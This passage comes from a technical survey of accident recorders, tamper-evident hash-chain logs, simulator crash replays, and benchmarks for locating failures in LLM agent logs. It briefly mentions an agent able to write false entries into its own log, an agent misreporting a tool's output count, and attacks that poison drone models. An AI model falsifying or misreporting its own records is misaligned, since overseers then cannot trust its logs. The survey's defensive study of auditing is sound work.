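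Vehicles under a newer UN regulation must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the regulation, the first international one for fully driverless systems, on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185.

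This DSSAD is closer to a combined EDR and DSSAD. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the working group's guidance combines time-stamped events with continuous data around a collision, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information. The group also agreed on a definition of "detected objects". A correction to the draft regulation, also on GlobalAutoRegs, made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after. With the images and the list of detected objects, an investigator could check whether the pedestrian was visible and whether the software registered a pedestrian. If it did, the fault probably lies in prediction or planning, and the investigator would need further records to tell which.

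The US may follow, since a parallel draft for countries under a different UN agreement, which includes the US, has the same image requirement. NHTSA explained in May 2026 that a US vote for such a text would require the US to begin its own rulemaking, but not to adopt the result. The UN group's members could not agree on fire-resistant storage in February, and in March they were still trying to define a near miss, which might be the best warning of a crash.

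### Recorders for robots and software agents

Robots have no equivalent of Part 563. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", a device like an aircraft's flight recorder that continuously stores sensor data and the relevant parts of the robot's internal state. A mock investigation used the invented case of Rose, the woman who fell in her kitchen, to examine how such a recorder would help. The recorder documented the robot's faults, but the investigators still needed interviews to explain them.

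OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what programs do, is the closest thing to a common format for software agents. It divides a run into spans, each covering one operation, such as a call to a language model or a tool. Each span has a start time, an end time and the identifier of the span that started it. In the refund example, a span for the whole request would contain one for reading the policy file, another for the failed call to the approval checker and a third for the payment. An investigator could use the identifiers to see which operation started which, even if the machines' clocks disagreed.

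OpenTelemetry also has conventions for naming the model, the tool and the amount of text that went in and out. In 2025, these conventions advised against capturing message content by default, so developers had to switch this on. A trace without content would show that the agent read a file before it paid, but not that the file gave a limit of 500 euros. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried to locate failures in logs that lacked the agents' inputs.

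The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, which include many systems for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. Other laws can change the period. These duties have not started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

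Article 12 states what the logs are for, including detecting risks, but for most systems it doesn't list what they must contain. Two companies could both comply even if only one kept the documents its agent had read. The refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, so its owner could choose what to record.

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

A company that keeps its own log can also edit it. One protection uses a hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short value. The same data always give the same value, and a good function makes it practically impossible to find different data that also give it. In a hash chain, the logging program hashes each record together with the previous hash:

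*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i*−1), *r*(*i*))

Here *r*(*i*) is the new record, *h*(*i*−1) is the previous hash, *H* is the hash function and *h*(*i*) is the new hash. The chain begins with an agreed value, *h*(0). Each hash therefore depends on all the records so far and their order.

We can illustrate this by applying a toy hash function to the refund agent's log. The function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The starting hash, *h*(0), is 0.

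| Record | Event | *r*(*i*) | 7 × *h*(*i*−1) + *r*(*i*) | *h*(*i*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads a limit of 500 euros | 500 | 500 | 15 |
| 2 | It asks the checker to approve 400 euros | 400 | 505 | 20 |
| 3 | The checker returns error code 503 | 503 | 643 | 61 |
| 4 | The agent pays 400 euros | 400 | 827 | 51 |

After the payment, the program sends the last hash, 51, to an outside party such as an insurer. Suppose an employee later changes record 3 from 503 to 200, a common code for success, to make it look as if the checker approved the refund. The third hash should now be 49, but the log still has 61, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice.

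A careful forger would also recalculate the later hashes. The third becomes 49 and the fourth 64, which makes the log consistent again. But the last hash no longer matches the insurer's copy, which is 51. If the forger deletes record 3, the last hash becomes 55, which doesn't match either. Without the outside copy, nobody could detect a complete recalculation.

The toy function is too weak for real use because the forger could also change the payment to 387 euros, which brings the last hash back to 51. With a standard function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement like this.

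A mismatch shows that the log has changed since the outside party received the hash. It doesn't show which record changed if the forger recalculated all the affected hashes. The hash also doesn't protect newer records. If the insurer had received only the second hash, 20, the forger could rewrite records 3 and 4 without causing a mismatch.

A hash chain can't reveal that a record was false from the start. If a faulty program, or an agent able to write to its own log, enters 200 when the checker returned 503, the chain preserves the false entry. Nor can the chain reveal an event that nobody recorded, such as the agent opening the staff handbook. A separate log on the checker's side would help with the false entry, because the two logs would not match.

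### AVGuard

Hoque and Hasan, in *AVGuard*, apply this method to automated cars. Their design collects short entries from the sensors and from the software for perception, positioning, planning and control. A perception entry contains the number of cars and pedestrians, for example, and a planning entry contains the current manoeuvre, such as a left turn. The logging program then processes each entry as follows:

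1. It encrypts everything except the timestamp so that only a law enforcement agency can read the contents.
2. It hashes the encrypted entry together with the previous hash.
3. It adds the manufacturer's digital signature, which makes it hard for the manufacturer to disown the entry later.
4. It attaches the timestamp and the identifiers of the vehicle and user, and stores the result.

At the end of each day, the program publishes the chains for that day's journeys on the web.

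Hoque and Hasan tested a prototype on a laptop with 12,000 perception entries that they generated from a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo. They report a storage overhead of 32 bytes per entry, the size of one SHA-256 hash, which comes to 384 kilobytes for the whole set. The signatures they used are 256 bytes each, so the full overhead per entry must be higher. It would still be tiny compared with the 4,000 gigabytes of data that they say an automated car produces in a day.

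They also tried a Bloom filter, a compact structure that checks whether an entry belongs to a set. It never rejects a genuine entry but occasionally accepts a false one. For 12,000 entries, the filter took up 14.04 kilobytes with a 1% false acceptance rate and 21.06 kilobytes with a 0.1% rate. It was slower to create and check than the hash chain, and the design still needs chained hashes to verify the order of the entries. With either method, the time grew in proportion to the number of entries. The prototype ran on stored data from one part of the driving software, so the test doesn't show whether the full system could keep up in a moving car.

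Hoque and Hasan claim that AVGuard can prevent every form of collusion between a dishonest owner, manufacturer and investigator. This seems too strong, because they assume that the logging program will collect and publish the logs whatever the attackers do. A manufacturer that controlled the program and held the signing key could alter an entry before the nightly publication, rebuild the chain and publish the false version. Publishing every minute would leave less time for this, but the manufacturer could still write the program to record false entries.

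The entries are also brief. If the recorded number of pedestrians drops from two to one just before a crash, the software may have stopped detecting someone who was still there. But the entry contains no positions or images, so an investigator can't tell which pedestrian was dropped from the count or whether that person had walked out of view.

### The price of fuller logs

Storage is a serious limit for cars. Cameras produce 20 to 40 megabytes a second, according to Hoque and Hasan, so 14 seconds of unprocessed images would take 280 to 560 megabytes. The seven items in the new US rule need an extra 1.33 kilobytes. The recorder also has to save its data while the car may be losing power, and manufacturers told NHTSA that even 20 seconds of simple readings could require larger capacitors. NHTSA estimated that the upgrade would cost $0.87 to $2.20 per unit. Storage is a much smaller problem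 for a language-model agent that works with text, because a transcript of 100,000 words takes up less than a megabyte.

Privacy problems are harder to solve with better hardware. A manufacturers' association objected that 20 seconds of EDR data would capture a lot of driving behaviour unrelated to the crash. NHTSA replied that EDRs don't record anything that identifies a person, that they overwrite their data unless there is a crash, and that the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee under US law. This defence is reasonable for speed and brake readings, but much weaker for street images, for the cabin video that an industry group including Allianz has proposed, and for an agent's transcript, which may contain whole emails from people who never agreed to deal with an agent.

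Protecting records against tampering can reduce privacy. AVGuard encrypts the contents of each entry, but it publishes the timestamp and the identifiers of the user and vehicle. Anyone who connected an identifier with a person could find out when that person travelled. Publishing only the last hash of each chain would be safer. Hash chains also make it harder to delete personal data, because verifying the chain requires the original records. A developer can avoid this by hashing each record separately and chaining those hashes. The company could then delete a customer's message, keep its hash and still verify the rest of the chain.

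Manufacturers also want to keep their algorithms secret. Kreutner and colleagues argue that raw sensor data would not be enough for an investigator, who has no access to the software that interpreted them. They want cars to record the software's output, such as the type, position and speed of each detected object. They also propose that cars send a copy of the regulated data to an independent trustee, which would release it only to authorised parties. The copy would survive if the car were destroyed, and the same trustee could hold the hashes.

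Recording the objects that a self-driving car detects is a good compromise, because it shows the software's mistakes without revealing its code. An investigator could establish that the car never detected a pedestrian. To find out why, someone would have to rerun the perception software on the original images, which often only the manufacturer can do.

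## Simulator replays of vehicle and drone accidents

Rerunning a car's perception software may show why it missed a pedestrian, but not whether detecting the pedestrian would have prevented the crash. The car would have braked, and from then on its cameras would have taken different images from the ones in the log.

Investigators can use a simulator to generate new sensor readings that match whatever the vehicle does. They rebuild the scene from the log and replay it unchanged to check that the accident happens again. Then they change one thing and see whether it still happens. This second run, called a counterfactual re-run, applies the but-for test by experiment. Researchers developed much of the method on drones before applying it to cars.

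### From a drone crash to faulty code

*From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes MAYDAY, a tool that traces drone crashes to errors in ArduPilot, a popular open-source control program. MAYDAY doesn't replay anything, but the later replay tools were designed to do what it could not.

ArduPilot steers a drone with chains of controllers. A position controller compares the drone's position with its target and sets a target velocity. A velocity controller then compares the actual velocity with that target and sets a target acceleration. An ordinary flight log contains these values but doesn't show which parts of the program ran. MAYDAY therefore adds logging instructions before the flight to the roughly 40% of the program's code blocks that affect the controllers.

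In the main example, a drone is carrying a parcel. To make up for the weight, the operator raises a setting called the gain, which determines how strongly the velocity controller reacts to an error. The drone flies normally for another 80 cycles of its control loop, then reaches a scheduled turn, becomes unstable and crashes. MAYDAY analyses the crash as follows:

1. It searches backwards from the crash for the controller that first drifted away from its target and stayed off it. Here this is the velocity controller, at cycle 4,930.
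2. It checks whether the recorded velocity agrees with the recorded acceleration. If they disagree, the program probably corrupted the sensor data. Here they agree, so the fault lies in a setting or a calculation.
3. It follows the program's log backwards from the bad acceleration target to the message that changed the gain, at cycle 4,850.

The result is a short list of code blocks for a person to read. In this case, the program's error was accepting a new gain without checking that the value was safe.

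Kim and colleagues tested MAYDAY on 10 accidents caused by real ArduPilot bugs, and it located the bug every time. The extra logging produced 1.3 gigabytes in 30 minutes and added an average delay of 3.32% relative to the control tasks' deadlines. MAYDAY relies on the log surviving the crash and on a sound controller design, and it doesn't cover mechanical failures.

### Replaying the wind

A drone's sensors record the combined effect of its motors and its surroundings. If an investigator changes the controller gain in a replay, the motors behave differently and the old readings no longer apply, but the wind should stay the same. *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) describes a way to separate the effect of the motors from that of the surroundings.

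Their tool, RVPlayer, uses a mathematical model of the vehicle. Let *s* be the drone's state (its position, velocity and orientation), *u* the commands to the motors and *d* the effect of outside forces. The real drone's state changes at the rate

*ṡ* = *F*(*s*) + *G*(*s*)*u* + *d*

where *F* and *G* describe how the drone moves and responds to its motors. The model makes the same calculation without *d*, which gives a predicted rate *ṡ*ₘ. The estimated disturbance is the difference:

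*d̂* = *ṡ* − *ṡ*ₘ

Suppose the model predicts that the drone will accelerate eastwards at 2 m/s², but it accelerates at only 0.5 m/s². RVPlayer records a disturbance of −1.5 m/s². If a different gain makes the motors produce 3 m/s² in the replay, the simulator adds the same disturbance and the drone accelerates at 1.5 m/s².

The replay is approximate because any error in the model also ends up in *d̂*, so a parcel missing from the model could look like wind. The replay also applies the recorded force even if the drone flies at a different speed than it did originally, which would change the real force of the air.

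The method saves storage because the drone needs to record disturbances in detail only when the model predicts its movement badly. In the worked example, RVPlayer's log grew by 0.17 gigabytes a day, compared with 4.04 for the built-in logger.

In that example, an attacker raises the gain of a delivery drone's velocity controller from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone makes deliveries for several days without trouble, then crashes when it has to turn sharply in a strong gust of wind. When Choi and colleagues replayed the flight, the drone crashed with the recorded disturbances but not without them. Cancelling the attacker's command also prevented the crash, while cancelling an unrelated command made no difference. The crash therefore needed both the high gain and the wind. MAYDAY wrongly identified the position controller as the source because all the controllers looked abnormal within 0.1 seconds of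 the turn.

A flight may contain many commands, so RVPlayer searches for the smallest set of changes that prevents the accident. It uses a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations, keeps the best and recombines them. The changes must not alter the flight before the accident, so the search can't prevent a crash just by switching off the drone.

RVPlayer also detects false sensor signals. If an unchanged replay doesn't end where the drone actually crashed, RVPlayer treats this as a sign that an attacker fed a sensor false signals. It then checks the sensors against the crash site and against each other, for example by comparing the altitudes measured by satellite positioning and the barometer.

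Choi and colleagues tested RVPlayer on four real and two virtual vehicles, five recordings of real automated driving, and 1,194 attacks of previously published types. They report that it found the cause of every attack without a false alarm, but they assume that attackers don't adapt their methods to evade it.

In both Kim and colleagues' example and Choi and colleagues' example, a drone crashed after someone raised the same kind of gain. The operator in the first was honest, while the second involved an attacker. A replay can identify the command that led to a crash, but finding out who sent it and why requires other evidence.

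### Finding causes in Apollo recordings

Cars have to deal with other road users as well as wind, and their recordings contain far more material than those of drones. Sun and colleagues used a tool called ACAV to cut a 17-second recording of an Apollo crash to 4 seconds. ACAV first divides a recording into frames of 0.08 seconds. It starts a new segment when the car's driving decisions change, or when the road layout and the nearby traffic change together. It then discards segments in which more than 80% of the frames lack anything relevant, such as a junction or a nearby vehicle.

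On 110 simulated accidents, this removed 62% of the frames before the crash and kept 94% of the frames that Sun and colleagues' safety rules marked as critical. Keeping only the last 4 seconds would have lost more than a quarter of the critical frames.

ACAV then uses hindsight. The recording shows where each car actually went, so ACAV can compare this with Apollo's predictions and plans at each moment. It looks for causes in a fixed order:

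1. Did Apollo decide to ignore the other road user?
2. Did it predict the wrong path for that road user?
3. Did it make an unsafe decision, such as overtaking at a junction?
4. Did it plan an unsafe speed?
5. If the plan was safe, did the car fail to follow it, for example because it skidded?

ACAV found at least one of these in 103 of the 110 accidents. The other seven were minor scrapes. But it also reported loss of control in all 103, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the rain or snow in every simulation. The weather may have contributed to all of these crashes, but ACAV doesn't rerun them on a dry road, so it can't show which would have happened anyway.

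To check ACAV's answers against known causes, Sun and colleagues planted eight faults in Apollo and collected another 1,206 accidents. ACAV gave the right answer for 271 of the 281 accidents with a fault in prediction and 793 of the 925 with a fault in planning. These results probably overstate ACAV's accuracy. One planted fault made Apollo ignore every other road user, which ACAV identified every time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the planted faults don't reflect real ones. They also counted an event as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others, although a brief error can cause a crash.

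### A red truck in a roundabout

*ROCAS* searches both the recorded scene and the software's settings. One of its cases involves LAV, an open-source driving system that won a 2021 competition in the CARLA simulator. A car running LAV enters a roundabout behind a red truck and suddenly stops, which could cause a rear-end collision.

ROCAS first replays the scene with the car and the other road users at their recorded positions, and the car stops again. ROCAS then keeps the software unchanged and searches for the smallest change to the scene that prevents the stop. It can alter the position, speed or colour of a vehicle, for example, or the weather, and it prioritises objects close to the car and in front of it. In this case, removing the truck lets the car drive on.

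ROCAS now compares the messages between the software's modules in the two recordings, one with the stop and one without. It scores the difference between two messages from 0 to 1 by averaging over their fields. Suppose a planning message contains a lane and four planned points. If the lanes match and one point differs, the score is (0 + 1/4)/2, or 1/8. Even a tiny difference between two values counts as a full mismatch, so there is always some background noise. ROCAS therefore looks for sudden rises in the score. It works back through the software from the driving commands to the module where a connected rise came first, which here is perception.

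Finally, ROCAS restores the truck and searches for the smallest change to that module's settings that prevents the stop. The car must still drive as before until shortly before the accident. The worked example includes these runs:

| Change | Does the car stop? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Remove the red truck | No |
| Raise the maximum speed from 35 to 50 km/h | Yes |
| Raise the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 | No |

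An engineer can use the threshold to find the faulty line of code. A neural network estimates from the camera image the probability that the car should brake. The estimate is normally close to zero when there is no red light, but the truck looked enough like a red light to raise it to about 0.2. The program brakes whenever the estimate is above 0.1. The paper's worked example raises the threshold to 0.5, but its table of results gives 0.2.

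The threshold passes the but-for test, but calling it the root cause seems to overstate its role. The network partly mistook a truck for a traffic light, and a higher threshold also makes the car less likely to brake for a real red light. In another case, LAV reacted to a traffic light meant for a different road, and ROCAS raised the same threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The changed settings did better than the originals on 200 slight variations of the recorded runs, but those tests provide little evidence about how the car would handle red lights elsewhere. *ROCAS* says that the tool can help tune settings but cannot fix them.

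The explanation is more convincing in a case from Apollo, which treated any object slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary and hit a car moving at 0.98 m/s. Either raising the car's speed to 1.2 m/s or lowering the threshold to 0.5 m/s prevented the collision.

The full test used 144 simulated accidents, which the researchers sorted into 12 types. Three of these types account for 116 of the accidents. ROCAS found a responsible setting for 10 of the types. In the other two, the software lacked a feature, such as a way to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side, so changing a setting could not help. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and identifying the responsible module before searching them cut the search by about 86% on average. Without that step, the search found nothing within 12 hours.

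### When there are no modules to blame

Some driving systems use a single trained network to turn sensor data into driving commands. For these, ROCAS can identify the object that triggered the accident, but there is no separate module or setting for it to find.

Changing the scene can still show what the car reacted to. If the roundabout car had used a single network, an investigator could leave the truck in place and make it blue. If the car then drove on, the colour mattered. If it still stopped, the investigator could test the truck's shape or position next. Developers could use the result to choose new training examples, but they would have to retrain the network and test it again because they couldn't fix the problem by editing one number.

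Systems with separate modules have the same problem on a smaller scale. ROCAS found the threshold that LAV applied to the braking network's output, but not why the network reacted to the truck.

Georgia Tech's *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes* describes FIRA, a tool for determining whether a drone crashed because an attacker had corrupted, or "poisoned", its machine-learning model. The team scheduled its findings for presentation at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

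### How far to trust a simulated crash

*ROCAS* uses simulated accidents because experiments on real roads cost too much and companies rarely publish their crash data. It argues that modern simulators closely reflect real conditions, but its test can't confirm this because both the accidents and the replays came from simulators. In the roundabout, the car stopped because a network's estimate was 0.2 instead of less than 0.1. A real photograph of the truck might easily produce a different estimate than a simulated image would.

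Choi and colleagues' test on real vehicles is better evidence that a simulator can reproduce a recorded flight. But they checked the counterfactual re-runs in their main example against other simulations, because nobody can recreate the same gust of wind outdoors.

If investigators rebuild the scene from the vehicle's own list of detected objects, as ROCAS does, a pedestrian the car never detected would be missing from the replay. The crash would then disappear only because the pedestrian was absent. Investigators would have to add the pedestrian from camera images or witness statements.

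Other road users may also react once the car behaves differently. If the roundabout car doesn't stop, a driver waiting to enter may hold back instead of pulling out. A simulator that moves the other cars along their recorded paths won't show this reaction. ROCAS limits the problem by keeping the car's behaviour almost unchanged until shortly before the accident. The replay is therefore most reliable for the first few moments after the behaviour changes, and is much weaker evidence of what would have happened later.

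Small differences can also change the outcome. In one of ROCAS's cases, Apollo braked hard behind two stopped cars, and moving one of the cars sideways by what appears to be 5 centimetres prevented the hard braking. Even two runs with the same settings can differ slightly, so an investigator should repeat both the original run and the changed one.

### Working from the recording alone

Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) avoid replays in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*. They study Volvo's driverless mining trucks, where an investigation usually starts with a short report from a person on site and several gigabytes of recorded data. ROCAS needs a scene that it can run again in a simulator, but Seegers and colleagues wanted a method that could start without anyone rebuilding the scene.

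Their system first uses ordinary software to find unusual signals and a language model to condense them into a timeline. Several language-model agents then look for causes separately, each with a different method. If the person who reported the incident suspected a cause, only one agent receives that suspicion, so it can't mislead the others. The system merges similar explanations and ranks them, partly by how many agents reached each one.

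Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past incidents that they had not used to develop it, giving it the code from before the engineers' repair. In 10 incidents, one of its top three explanations named a file that the engineers later changed. A single agent with the same model and tools did this in 8, though Seegers and colleagues caution that the difference could be due to chance. The system's median cost was $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent.

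Finding the right file is easier than explaining the failure. Two Volvo engineers who knew the actual repairs judged the top three explanations for each incident. One accepted at least one explanation in 9 incidents, the other in 4. In 3 incidents, the system found the right file or module but neither engineer accepted its explanation. The timelines were more dependable. In 8 incidents, both engineers thought the timeline narrowed the search to the right area. But a timeline built from unusual signals can omit a cause that produced no unusual signal, such as a message that never arrived.

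One incident shows why it can help to withhold a suspected cause from some of the agents investigating a failure. A truck approached the edge of a ramp that it was supposed to treat as a forbidden drop. It stopped there, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. Its speed had briefly exceeded the limit, so the person who reported the problem blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's explanations followed this theory. In the larger system, an agent that had not seen the theory found the actual fault. The truck searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, and briefly going too fast had switched the search off. The system ranked this explanation third because only one agent had found it.

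Seegers and colleagues suggest using simulation to test such explanations in future. For the ramp, an engineer could repeat the approach just below and just above the speed at which the search switches off. If the truck drove onto the edge equally often at both speeds, that would be evidence against the explanation.

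## Benchmarks of labelled failures in language-model agents

Seegers and colleagues could check their system's answers because Volvo's engineers had already repaired the faults. Developers of language-model agents rarely have a repair to compare with. Instead, people read the logs of failed runs and label the agent and step they hold responsible. These labelled runs form a benchmark, and researchers count how often an automatic method agrees with the labels.

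Most of these benchmarks produce two scores. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the labelled agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because a method can name the right agent but the wrong one of its steps.

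### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When from questions in GAIA and AssistantBench, two tests for AI assistants. Of its 184 logs, 126 come from teams of agents that a program called CaptainAgent assembled to suit each question. These logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have between 5 and 130 steps.

Three experts divided up the logs. For each log, they recorded the agent and step at fault, an explanation, and whether they were sure. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, rather than taking a majority vote, and checked one another's labels. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. If an agent had failed to find something on the web, the experts had to visit the pages themselves to see whether the information was there.

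Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of asking a language model for the answer:

- Whole log at once: the model reads everything and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model chooses the half of the log that contains the mistake, then half of that half, until one step remains.

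The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o when it also received the correct answer to the question the agents had failed to solve.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, short logs | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
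| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log was the best method for identifying which agent caused the failure, but the worst for identifying the step where it went wrong. Zhang and colleagues think this is because judging an agent requires a wide view of the run, while language models have trouble picking out one detail in a long text. When the methods weren't given the correct answer to the task, all three did worse than random guessing at finding the step in the short logs. This matters because developers may not know the correct answer when an agent fails at a real task.

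Long logs are probably hard for the other two methods because their errors compound. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, a step-by-step reading reaches step 30 only 23% of the time. Binary search on a 32-step log takes five decisions, and a model that gets each one right 80% of the time will get all five right in only about a third of logs. On the longest Magentic-One logs, those with more than 92 steps, all three methods found almost none of the labelled steps.

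A step score means little without the length of the log. A score of 30% would be nine times as good as chance on a 30-step log, where a random guess is right about 3.3% of the time, but slightly worse than chance on a 3-step log. Scores that count near misses as correct need more caution. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the label, reading the whole Magentic-One log gave a score of 43%. But that window covers 11 steps, so if the error was near the middle of a 30-step log, a random guess would fall within it 37% of the time.

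All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. Their answers about any single run are unreliable, but a developer may still be able to use their combined results from 58 logs to decide which agent to improve first.

### Newer models and shorter prompts

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran ten methods on Who&When with models newer than GPT-4o, giving them the correct answers to the agents' tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 40% of the labelled steps in the short logs when it read the whole log at once. On the long Magentic-One logs, the procedure evidently mattered more than the model. With the same whole-log method, Sonnet 5.5 found only 2 of the 58 labelled steps, no better than GPT-4o. It found 17 with A2P, a prompt that guides it through causal reasoning, and 21 (36%) with RAFFLES, which proposes a faulty step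 and then checks the proposal over several rounds.

The highest score across all 184 logs in these tests was 46.7%, for Luo and colleagues' own method, CoLFA. It uses fixed rules to reorganise the log and then asks a language model once:

1. Keep every step by the agent that produced the final result.
2. Find the agent that last handed work to it, and trace that agent's contribution backwards through numbers, identifiers and quotations that recur in the log.
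3. Add the steps in which other agents supplied instructions or data.
4. Replace repeated passages with references, add a brief timeline of the whole run, and ask the model for the decisive step.

CoLFA used about 7,100 tokens (word fragments) per log, compared with 8,200 for a plain reading of the whole log and 141,200 for the method that used the most. It had a smaller lead in accuracy, finding 86 of the labelled steps while the next best method with the same model found 82. It also can't find the right step if its rules leave that step out. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When for a different method, but results from separate papers are hard to rank when the models and prompts differ.

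Luo and colleagues also used LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. Here the methods did not receive the correct answers. CoLFA found the exact step in 23.6% of the logs, compared with about 1% when the same model simply read the whole log. CoLFA did far better than guessing, but its answers were on average 35 steps from the label, so a developer who started reading there would often be in the wrong part of the run.

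### What the agents' inputs add

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant to measure how much the inputs missing from Who&When matter. The benchmark records both the inputs and outputs of 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software.

Chen and colleagues' main method was itself an agent that searched the log for evidence. With full logs, it named the right step in 30% of runs and the right agent in 66%. When they removed the inputs and the system description, these scores fell to 17% and 54%. They report that full logs improved the scores by 76% and 22%, but these are relative figures, and the absolute gains are 13 and 12 percentage points. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%, and removing only the system description lowered it to 23%.

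This is good evidence for storing inputs. On TraceElephant, a model prompted to read the whole log at once found 28% of the steps, compared with 17% when prompted to read it step by step. Zhang and colleagues reported the opposite order. The inputs may help a model connect distant parts of a log, but the two tests also used different runs, so the reason for the difference isn't clear.

### Types of failure

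A developer can know which step went wrong without knowing what kind of mistake it was. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure based on more than 1,600 logs from teams of agents. The paper reports that poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as errors by individual models.

MAST is better suited to describing a whole system than to diagnosing one run. It groups failures by whether they concern the system's design, the coordination between agents or the checking of results, but it doesn't label the step that decided each failure. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled each of 170 failed runs with both that step and one of nine categories, including inventing information, misreading a tool's output and making an invalid tool call. When they applied their method to 1,022 MAST logs, 7.6% received a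 category that MAST lacks, such as a system failure.

### Checking each step against rules

AgentRx, Barke and colleagues' method, first uses a language model to turn the agent's instructions and tool descriptions into rules. Each rule has a condition for applying it and a test that the step must pass. AgentRx also writes new rules as it goes through the log. In one run, an agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx wrote a rule that the reported number must match the tool's output, and a recount showed that it did not. A language model then reads the log and all the rule violations, and chooses the first violation that explains the failure.

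For the refund agent in the earlier example, a rule might require approval before every payment. The payment made while the checker was down would break this rule, but relying on the outdated policy file would not break any rule unless one covered the age of documents. Without such a rule, AgentRx might identify the payment as the decisive error, even if the decisive error was relying on the file.

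Barke and colleagues report a similar mistake. Magentic-One's planner falsely assumed that a PDF had been downloaded and based its plan on that assumption. AgentRx did not detect this error and attributed the failure to step 51, where a safety filter blocked the agent. The planner's error had occurred much earlier and led to the block.

They claim that AgentRx improves step accuracy by an average of 75% in relative terms over earlier work, namely a modified version of Zhang and colleagues' method. A more informative comparison is with the same model, GPT-5, reading the log without AgentRx. In its best settings, AgentRx added 13 percentage points on τ-bench, a test with simulated shop customers, but only 4 on Magentic-One. It added 2 on Flash, a Microsoft system that investigates faults in cloud services, and the best setting there used a checklist of failure categories without the violations.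 Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports a gain of 23.6 points over prompting, but for an earlier release with 115 runs.

### Tracing errors through a graph

*AgentTrace* diagnoses failures without a language model. It turns the log into a graph in which each action is a point. Arrows connect consecutive actions by the same agent, messages to the actions that receive them, and data to the actions that use them. The program follows the arrows backwards from the visible error to collect possible causes. It then ranks them by 17 features, such as how early an action came, how many later actions depended on it, and whether the action's text contains words like "error" or "maybe".

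This method took 0.12 seconds per log and put the right action first in 94.9% of 550 logs. The score is much less impressive given that a program generated every run from a template and planted one bug in it, with 60% of the bugs in step 2 or 3. Always choosing the more common of those two steps would be right at least 30% of the time without reading the log. Features based on position alone reached 87.3%, while those based on the text reached 28.7%.

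*AgentTrace* argues that this is more than an artefact of the benchmark, because early planning decisions in many real systems affect everything that follows. That may be true of some systems, but the benchmark can't establish it, because its designers chose where to put the bugs.

### Small trained models

Calling a large language model for every failed run is slow and expensive. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one to write training examples. The language model rewrote failed runs so that each contained a different error at a known step, producing 4,168 examples. StepFinder converts each step of a log into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network processes the sequence in both directions and gives every step an error score.

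The final score also includes a mild preference for early steps. At step *t* of a log with *T* steps, StepFinder adds a multiple of

*b*(*t*) = −(*t* − 1)/(*T* − 1)

so the penalty grows from 0 at the first step to its full size at the last. The preference is supposed to stop the network from blaming late symptoms. Without it, accuracy fell by about 3 points on both parts of Who&When. With it, StepFinder found 29.6% of the steps in the short logs and 23.0% in those from Magentic-One. It took 0.61 seconds per short log, compared with 2.92 for the fastest of the prompting methods tested.

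In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) add a summary of each agent's behaviour, so the network's assessment of a step can depend partly on which agent took it. They trained ASCon on 3,208 runs from the TracerTraj collection. It found the right step in 63.3% of 790 other runs from that collection, compared with 52.7% for StepFinder.

Both models did much worse on unfamiliar logs. On Who&When, without further training, ASCon found 20.1% of the steps and StepFinder 19.0%, a difference of two logs. Random guessing would find about 14%. Zhu and colleagues trained their own version of StepFinder on failures from the same kinds of systems as in Who&When, and it found about 28% overall. A developer who wants to use a small model will probably need to train it on their own agents' failures.

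ASCon was more useful for helping another model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, found 22.3% of the steps on Who&When by itself and 43.5% with ASCon's scores.

### Scores side by side

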